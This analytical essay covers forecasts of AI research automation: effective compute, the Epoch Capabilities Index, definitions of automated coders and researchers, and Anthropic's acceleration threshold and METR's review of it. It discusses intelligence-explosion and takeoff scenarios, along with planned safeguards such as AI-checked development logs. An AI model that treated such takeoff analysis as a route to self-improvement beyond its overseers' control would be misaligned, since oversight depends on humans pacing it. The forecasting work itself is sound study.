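Effective compute cannot represent this kind of progress well. If an old method can never reach a new one's level, S has no finite value. The 2019 text collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To use 10²⁵ FLOP in one pass through it, a model would need about 190 trillion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Nobody knows whether such a model would match a modern one, or whether anyone could train it. For abilities that came from training models to follow instructions, a forecaster can still measure how much larger a model without that training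 must be to do as well, but only up to the level where such models stop improving.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If C leaves out the teacher's training, S appears to jump more than thirtyfold. Yet a company whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to get beyond that model's level, only to reach it with less compute.

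For takeoff, the question is whether AI researchers could improve data as fast as they improve code. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the past progress came from trying different selections of text and measuring the results, which AI could do well. But most of their collections are selections from the same finite archive of web pages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data will slow such an explosion but not prevent it. The AI Futures Project's model has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

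### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Most of the evidence so far concerns learning to predict text. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so its gains probably vary across tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. For three of them, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a sudden jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. These three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. A gain that was equal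 across tasks would have appeared there too, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Companies introduced longer reasoning, more run-time compute and heavier reinforcement learning within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. C counts only training compute, so any improvement from longer thinking is counted in S. But unlike a better training algorithm, longer thinking uses more compute for every answer, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers at once.

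Cunningham and colleagues address this in an appendix by splitting software efficiency into two parts. One part multiplies training compute and the other multiplies the compute for running models, and research improves each separately. The split is more realistic, but it adds several elasticities that nobody has measured well.

### A capability index in place of effective compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project switched the default measure shown in its online model from effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its members thought effective compute needed some measure of capability anyway, to settle what counts as the same level of capability, and they found it increasingly hard to treat training compute as a single quantity that determines capability.

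The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It rests on a formula from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams:

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Every model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped curve σ converts these values into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates all these values jointly, using a Bayesian model that also gives a range of uncertainty. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula doesn't use training compute or release dates, so any link between the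 index and compute is an empirical finding.

The AI Futures Project then assumes that the index is a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. It fixed the line with two numbers from August 2026, a frontier score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. If g is the current growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year, the line is

ECI = 161 + (15 / g) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ E_now)

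With this calibration, forecasters who disagree about g can still agree on dates. If a threshold lies at 191 points, the index reaches it in two years on the present trend, whether effective compute grows 10-fold or 50-fold a year. Anyone can also check the forecast against published scores, which isn't possible with a figure in base-year FLOP.

Uncertainty about the growth of software efficiency matters again if training compute departs from its trend. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and software efficiency grows 3-fold, g is 1.18, each tenfold gain in effective compute is worth 12.8 points, and software contributes 6.1 of the 15 points a year. If software efficiency instead grows 10-fold, g is 1.70, a tenfold gain is worth 8.8 points, and software contributes 8.8 of the 15 points. If training compute then stopped growing while software efficiency kept growing at the same rate, the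 30 points to the threshold would take 4.9 years in the first case and 3.4 in the second. The line also still depends on the assumption that a tenfold gain from software equals a tenfold gain from chips, so changing the units doesn't address scale dependence.

Direct estimates of how many points a tenfold gain adds also differ. Cunningham and colleagues use 15, but the slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues measured within Llama families converts to roughly 9 points on the index's scale. The higher figure comes from comparing models from different years, so it probably counts some gains from software as gains from compute, because later models tend to have both more compute and better software.

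A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates scores from benchmarks in one field, such as software engineering, and these scores may be better for forecasting automated coding. Comparisons with people are harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

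Modellers can defend using one number because it has predicted well. In the original study, the index explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues add that capability has risen close to linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of the index has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, more than twice as fast as for models without reasoning.

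This supports extrapolating the index a year or two ahead while compute and software both keep growing. It gives much weaker support for using the product C × S to model a takeoff, when software might grow much faster than hardware. The two have risen together so far, so many ways of combining them would fit the same history. The trend has also changed once already. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, and extending the line that September would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

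## What counts as automating coding or research

A threshold in effective compute or index points marks the point at which AI can do something specific, such as replace a company's coders. Forecasters define these milestones differently, and company leaders often leave them undefined. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away", according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. An automated AI researcher could mean anything from a good assistant to a replacement for the whole research staff.

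The same paper divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding belongs mainly to designing and running experiments, and research taste to the other two stages. Some milestones cover only coding, while others, such as the superhuman AI researcher, cover all four stages. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a company has reached that milestone when it would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

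| Milestone | Source | What AI has to do | Compared with | Cost and speed | Research taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks | Davidson | Readily do that share of cognitive tasks across the economy | People now doing the tasks | Using AI has to be profitable | Needed for 100% |
| Superhuman coder | AI 2027 | Do the coding involved in AI research | The company's best coder | 30 copies per coder, each 30 times as fast | Not needed |
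| Automated coder, as a staffing choice | AI Futures Project | Be worth more to the company than its engineers | All its engineers, without AI | Left to the company's judgement | Not needed |
| Automated coder, as an operational test | AI Futures Project | Match the coding staff's output with no people | All its coders, without AI | Has to run on 5% of the company's compute | Not needed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Be worth more to the company than human researchers | The world's best researchers, without AI | Left to the company's judgement | Needed |
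| Full automation of AI research | *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | Replace every researcher at the company | The company's average researcher | 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast | Needed |
| 99% of research tasks | Kwa | Do all but 1% of AI research tasks | People now doing the tasks | Not counted | No separate term |

### Shares of tasks and staffing choices

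Davidson and Kwa count tasks, which suits their equations because the share of tasks automated, f, appears in them directly. Deciding what to count is difficult. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, but a forecaster could also weight them by the hours people spend on them, or weight them all equally. The choice makes a large difference for coding because, besides writing code, coders spend time working out what to write and whether it works. The share of coding tasks that AI can do may therefore be much smaller than the share of code it writes.

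The list of tasks also changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that as AI takes over more of the research, people may spend more time checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. Suppose a team has 100 equal tasks and AI takes over 80 of them, but this creates 30 new supervising and checking tasks for people. AI then does 80% of the old list but only 62% of the new list of 130 tasks, and people have 50 tasks left instead of 20. A forecaster who keeps using an old list could report nearly full automation even when staff have as much work as before.

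Kwa's 99% milestone leaves out the last 1% of tasks, which matters a great deal in his equations. Human labour per remaining task is proportional to 1/(1 − f), which is 100 when f is 99% and 1,000 when f is 99.9%, and grows without limit as f approaches 100%. The S-shaped curve he uses for f never reaches 100%, so any milestone in his model has to be short of full automation. Which tasks remain also matters, because people still direct the research if the last 1% is choosing what to work on.

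Defining an automated coder by a staffing choice avoids counting tasks. Under this definition, a leading company has an automated coder if it would rather fire its engineers than give up AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, and doesn't measure what they achieve together. Suppose the engineers without AI produce 1 unit of useful code a week, AI without engineers produces 1.1, and both together produce 3. The company has an automated coder by this definition, but it would lose almost two thirds of its output if it fired the engineers. The definition is therefore weaker than the corresponding milestone for researchers, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes as making people unnecessary.

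The staffing choice also depends on how the company has organised itself. Engineers who use AI may get out of practice at working without it, and the company may come to depend on code that only AI can maintain at a reasonable cost. Giving up AI would then cost more even if AI stopped improving. The operational test is less sensitive to this because it compares the AI's work in a present-day company with no human coders to what the coders would do without AI. It also limits the AI to 5% of the company's compute. Without a limit, an AI could pass the test by using every chip, leaving none for experiments. But if the limit is 5% of the compute the company owns when the AI arrives, an AI that needs too much compute one year could pass the next just because the company has bought more chips.

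### Average or best, fast or cheap

The superhuman coder is a much more demanding standard than the automated coder. To meet it, a company with 1,000 coders would need to be able to run 30,000 copies of an AI, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would do 900 times as much as 1,000 coders as good as that one. An automated coder only has to equal the existing staff, so AI that writes excellent code slowly or at great expense could qualify as one long before it was a superhuman coder.

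Davidson and Houlden, in their Forethought paper, use the same pair of numbers to define full automation of AI research, but the AI copies match the company's average researcher rather than its best coder, and the factor of 30 is how fast they think rather than how fast they finish tasks. Thinking 30 times as fast won't finish a task 30 times as fast if most of the task is waiting for a test to run. Davidson and Houlden still treat the two milestones as roughly equal, because they think a superhuman coder is better at coding and "maybe a bit worse" at ideas.

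Automating coding may not amount to automating research. AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder leaves out choosing research directions, so an AI could meet it and still be far worse at that than an average researcher. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from automated coding to automated research depends partly on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated. A forecaster can treat the two as one milestone only if they think research taste improves along with coding.

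Davidson and Houlden use rank to measure the gap between AI that matches the average researcher and AI that matches the best. They guess that the median technical expert at a leading company is about the 1,000th best in the world, and that going from the company's average to the world's best is a 100-fold improvement in rank. The AI Futures Project defines its later milestones by similar gaps. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher exceeds the median one. In rank, the step from median to top is a factor of 1,000, so two further steps of that size are a factor of a million. This part of the scale is pure extrapolation, because nobody ranks above first.

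The remaining milestones extend beyond AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at these tasks, while artificial superintelligence exceeds the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional. The AI Futures Project estimates general abilities from research abilities in its model, and describes this conversion as very rough. Davidson's AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks is close to top-expert-dominating AI in breadth, but it only has to do the work well enough to replace the people now doing it, so the two milestones could be some distance apart.

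### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have their own milestones for when to run safety tests or tighten security. The earliest were based on growth in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute rose 4-fold. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for them at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for them at every 6-fold rise.

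How often such a rule triggers tests depends on the estimate of software efficiency. A 4-fold rise in effective compute takes seven months if it grows 10.7-fold a year, and about four months if it grows 50-fold. A company that underestimated its own algorithmic progress would test too rarely, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Anthropic also used effective compute to define a dangerous capability. In March 2025 it separated two thresholds for AI research: AI that can fully automate entry-level research work, and AI that can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", defined as two years' worth of growth in effective compute in a single year. Anthropic estimated past growth at about 35 times a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold in a year. Doubling the pace and growing 1,000-fold in a year are the same threshold only if that estimate is right.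 With Epoch AI's growth rate of 10.7 times a year, two years' growth is only 114-fold, and a 1,000-fold rise in a year would require almost three times the usual pace.

Other companies' 2025 frameworks set different thresholds. OpenAI's most serious level for AI self-improvement required either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. That is close to Forethought's definition, but it doesn't require the extra copies and speed.

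Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for the acceleration of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. A company could therefore cross the threshold without having an automated coder or automating any particular share of tasks, and with all its researchers still working.

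### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of the available tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, the case that the July threshold covers.

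Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July and addressed both full automation and acceleration. The report calls a doubled pace a "potential early warning", as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic mainly had in mind a much more extreme danger, in which self-reinforcing AI research raises effective compute by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. The lower end of that range equals the 1,000-fold rise that had defined dramatic acceleration in 2025.

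Anthropic concluded that AI could not yet substitute for its entire research staff. Part of the evidence was CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace the staff would score about 85%. An unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. CoBench is closer to the daily work of research than the index is, but it doesn't test whether a model would choose good problems, because people had already chosen them.

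The published report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall acceleration above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

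METR reported the same day that, by its own measurement, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast by October as before. That week, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the threshold. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR compared the new pace with March 2024 to October 2025. The industry as a whole progressed quickly in that period, which makes the comparison fairly demanding, but Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make its later increase look bigger than it was. The condition about causes is also ambiguous. METR guessed that AI accounted for about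 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That isn't enough if the whole doubling has to come from AI, but Anthropic had met the condition if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of the doubling.

On 10 November, in an amendment to the filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since a doubling can be observed or expected. But the amendment doesn't settle whether Cotra was right about the models that already existed, or whether METR was right about those of July. Counting expected doublings makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waits for a confirmed doubling will have lost months of preparation. It also means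 that the date of crossing depends partly on the company's own judgement.

The date mattered because Anthropic had planned to finish several safeguards by the time its models reached the threshold. These included ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development that AI checks for problems, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bug bounties do. Mowshowitz judged in his review of the August report that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them.

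### What outsiders could check

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. It suggests that outside groups start with two they can estimate from public sources: how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its compute. Neither metric directly tests any milestone in the table. A company that preferred AI to its engineers might still keep hiring engineers, as long as people and AI together did better than AI alone. Headcount would probably fall only some time after the milestone, and it could also fall because the company was short of money.

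The division of compute is relevant to the 5% limit in the test for an automated coder. It can show how much compute a company uses to run AI internally, but not how much useful work the AI does. The paper also proposes tracking compute as a share of all research spending, which governments could collect in confidence. A rising share could be a sign that AI is replacing labour, but at present it would be hard to interpret, because compute spending at the leading companies is growing so fast that the share would probably rise even without automation.

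The proposal closest to the automated coder is an experiment comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Comparing the first two groups is the operational test on a small scale, and the mixed group would show how much people still add. The paper rates such experiments as moderately feasible, since skilled participants are expensive and results depend on who takes part. The choice of tasks could also decide the result, because short, well-defined tasks favour AI working alone, while long, ambiguous ones favour collaboration. Outside researchers can usually run these experiments only with released models, which may lag behind those companies use internally.

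Research taste is harder to test. Current evaluations mostly cover software engineering, though the paper cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The systems outdid human experts in some cases, but the experiment tested choosing between ideas, not coming up with a good one. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about whether AI has reached the milestones that require taste. They could estimate the number of copies and the speed in Forethought's definition from a company's compute and the cost of running its models, but they couldn't tell whether each copy was as good as an average researcher.

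Measuring the share of tasks that are automated requires data from inside the company, for example from surveys or software that tracks how researchers spend their time. Anthropic has published a graph of changes in the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation. Outsiders can follow the trend but can't check how Anthropic defined the tasks or judged the levels.

Anthropic's threshold looks easier to check, because anyone can plot public benchmark scores over time, but the most capable models may never be public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the data from released models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the continuing acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. The tests are also falling behind the models, so METR's latest review of public models,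 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's records and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

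## How much effective compute a threshold is assumed to need

To put a date on a milestone, a modeller has to assume how much effective compute it needs. Nobody has observed that amount for full automation, so modellers estimate it from indirect evidence. Cotra and Davidson started from the human brain. More recent forecasters take something they can measure, such as the length of the tasks AI completes, how much it speeds up coders or how much money it earns, and extend the trend to a value that they think marks the milestone.

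### The brain and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson used two thresholds, one for the end of takeoff and one for its start. For the end, he raised Cotra's distribution by one order of magnitude because doing all cognitive tasks is harder than having a transformative impact. His median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For the start, he subtracted four orders of magnitude, his estimate of the distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. This gives 10³² FLOP for AI that can readily do 20% of tasks, where "readily" includes the condition that organisations could adapt to the AI within a year.

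Although the figure of 10³⁶ FLOP is based on the brain, most of it comes from assumptions about how inefficiently 2020 methods learn, which are much harder to check than the speed of a brain. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, and *GATE* points out that this is twelve orders of magnitude less than 10³⁶. By 2023, developers had already trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

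Davidson first set an upper limit on the gap. The range from 3 × 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP spans 11.5 orders of magnitude. He doubted that 300 times more effective compute than the lower figure, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, would be enough for 20% of tasks, so he put the gap at under nine orders of magnitude.

Experience with language models suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude between the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might close the gap, which would take about 90,000 times as much compute. He also cited projections in which models master some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. He expected a wider gap for jobs because they vary more than benchmarks do.

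Comparisons between brains gave a much smaller number. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this to a brain ten times as large, a step he called heroic, and got about 120 extra points. A network ten times as large might take 100 times as much compute (two orders of magnitude) to train. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft of his report, he made a similar argument using chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a network three times as large takes about ten times as much compute to train. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of cognitive tasks even with training, one order of magnitude might cover the whole gap.

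Both comparisons treat intelligence as a single quantity, as Davidson acknowledged. But AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it might do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to automate all of it.

The gap could also be wider if harder tasks require a model to act for longer before it learns how well it did. If AI can learn a fifth of all tasks from ten-second exercises but needs month-long ones for the hardest, the difference in length alone adds about five orders of magnitude to the gap. How companies organise work could narrow it. The tasks within a job depend on each other, and companies usually need decades to rearrange them so that a machine can do some of them. If takeoff lasts only a few years, they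 won't have time, and AI that can readily do a fifth of the work may have to be almost as capable as AI that can do all of it.

Davidson's best guess was four, and he thought anything from about one to eight was plausible. None of this evidence measures the gap. The estimates from language models and from brain size differ by a factor of about 1,000 in effective compute, and he used his judgement to choose between them.

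### Crossing the gap

Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year on average if only people did the research. At that rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. His Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the economy together with hardware and software research, adds further delays that raise the estimate to about twelve years. Including the work that AI does during takeoff lowers the estimate to five years.

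The usual headline figure is even shorter, a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5, from 10,000 simulations that Davidson ran with different parameter values. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, another write-up, reports a median of 3.6. Takeoff is faster in the simulations than in the best-guess case partly because Davidson rejected any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Wide gaps tend to imply this, so the median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median takeoff of about three years is therefore not the result for a gap of four. The simulations also allow for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI may be doing much more than 20% of the research by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

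Both thresholds also fall if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Under Davidson's assumptions, the world would have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of the first AI able to do everything, so developers could instead train a weaker model earlier and give it far more time on each problem. He thought this could lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, and including this effect brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

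Critics have objected to how the model fills in the rest of the automation curve. The user chooses the requirement for 100% of tasks and the size of the gap, and the code places every other point at a fixed multiple of the gap below the top. For 5% of tasks the multiple is 9.5/7, or about 1.36. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, but still puts 20% of tasks at 10³². The gap widens from four to seven orders of magnitude, so raising the requirement for the hardest tasks lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP. This also affects dates, because the model assumes that investors greatly increase their spending once AI can automate 6% of tasks. In this example they do so about two and a half years earlier.

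The code makes the effective compute distance below 20% of tasks half as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. There is some reason to link the two, since tasks that are close together in difficulty above 20% may also be close together below it. But Davidson expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%.

A second objection is to his conclusion that, for a given final requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. This follows in the model because a wider gap lets AI start helping sooner while everything else stays the same. But whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make AI less useful in research, in which case a slower takeoff could accompany later full automation. The conclusion holds only to the extent that the width of the gap and AI's usefulness in research are independent, as the model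 assumes.

### GATE's version

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, takes the gap from Davidson and its default requirement, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, from Cotra. Users can set the requirement anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The automated share f, here of all labour tasks in the economy, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log E − log E_start) / (log T − log E_start)

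T is the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, and E_start is the level at which further automation begins. Below E_start, the share of tasks automated stays at f₀, the share already automated, which Epoch AI sets at 10%.

GATE sets the gap between E_start and T as a fraction of the distance from the largest existing training run to T, rather than as a fixed number. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. The default fraction is 0.55, so the gap is about 5.9 orders of magnitude and E_start is about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Each order of magnitude above E_start automates another 15% of tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings lead to full automation in 2034.

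Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the fraction of 0.55. It cites studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial share of work within a decade, and assumes that a decade adds five orders of magnitude of compute, which gives 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. The size of the gap depends on this forecast of when automation will begin. The calculation also seems to leave out algorithmic progress, since five orders of magnitude a decade is close to the growth of training compute alone. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a decade adds more than ten orders of magnitude, and the same reasoning would leave a gap of only about half an order of magnitude.

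The base year is another source of error. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 methods, while GATE normally counts software efficiency from the start of its simulation, in 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year between those years, the same requirement would be about 2.4 orders of magnitude lower in GATE's units.

It is also hard to tell how close current models are to brain-based thresholds. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the best models of 2026 are at about 10²⁹ FLOP, three orders of magnitude short of Davidson's threshold for 20% of tasks. With 50-fold annual growth, they would be at about 10³³ FLOP, past that threshold.

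### Extending the time horizon

Extrapolating from capability trends avoids this problem because it starts from what present models can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of a software task by how long skilled people need to do it. The forecasters plot the horizon against their estimate of effective compute, then extend the line to find how much effective compute is needed for the horizon to reach a length they take to mean automated coding.

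Suppose AI now completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, this time horizon doubles every four months, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The horizon then doubles three times for each order of magnitude. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 11 times, which takes 3.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

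This calculation assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of additional effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less than the one before. If the first doubling takes d orders of magnitude and each later one takes r times as much as its predecessor, n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, this sum never exceeds d / (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The table compares the two kinds of growth from the same starting point, using r = 0.9 for illustration.

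| Horizon required for automated coding | Doublings from one hour | Orders of magnitude needed, exponential | Orders of magnitude needed, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 working year | 11.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 working years | 12.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 working years | 17.6 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

Kokotajlo has asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years. Under exponential growth, the two differ by 3.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If growth is faster than exponential, they differ by only about one order of magnitude, but the forecaster then has to estimate r, which is hard to do from a short and noisy trend. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa wrote that this parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle its value.

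The AI Futures Project has a theoretical reason for preferring faster-than-exponential growth in AI's time horizon. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which never happens under exponential growth. A reader of the project's blog objected that AI needs only a longer horizon than one person could manage in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, just over 16 doublings from one hour, so an exponential trend could reach that length too. This objection to the argument seems valid. An automated coder needs only a finite horizon in any case, and the argument doesn't show that the doublings will get easier before AI reaches it.

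The data are also ambiguous. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. This could be the beginning of faster-than-exponential growth. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards the explanation that companies had just begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, which they could not keep increasing at that pace once it made up most of their training. His reason was that progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, and nobody expects those to become infinite. Readers of the 2026 analysis also noticed that growth in horizons at the 80% success rate, which the AI Futures Project uses, had not sped up as clearly as growth in those at 50%.

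METR's measurements also have flaws. The people who set the times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so those times may be too short compared with the others. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a model that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, which limits how far METR can follow the trend.

The required horizon is not based on any measurement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new METR data. At that rate, the lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, if growth is exponential.

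### Extending coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed coding uplift as a better basis for the threshold. Uplift here is the factor by which AI speeds up a leading company's coders. When AI is no help the uplift is 1, so they extrapolate the part above 1, which they expect to grow roughly exponentially. If U is the uplift now, U_AC the uplift at the threshold and d the doubling time of (uplift − 1), the wait is

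d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 at the threshold, with the part above 1 doubling every 5 months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. Uplift would therefore reach 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until then, the threshold is about 1.8 orders of magnitude above the August 2026 level. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 15 points a year, the threshold is about 27 points higher on that index.

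The evidence for the present uplift of 2 is thin. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplies the labour of all AI researchers, not just coders, by 1.7. The value of (uplift − 1) is 75 times higher in Anthropic's survey than in METR's lowest figure. That is a difference of more than six doublings, which is more than the whole forecast covers.

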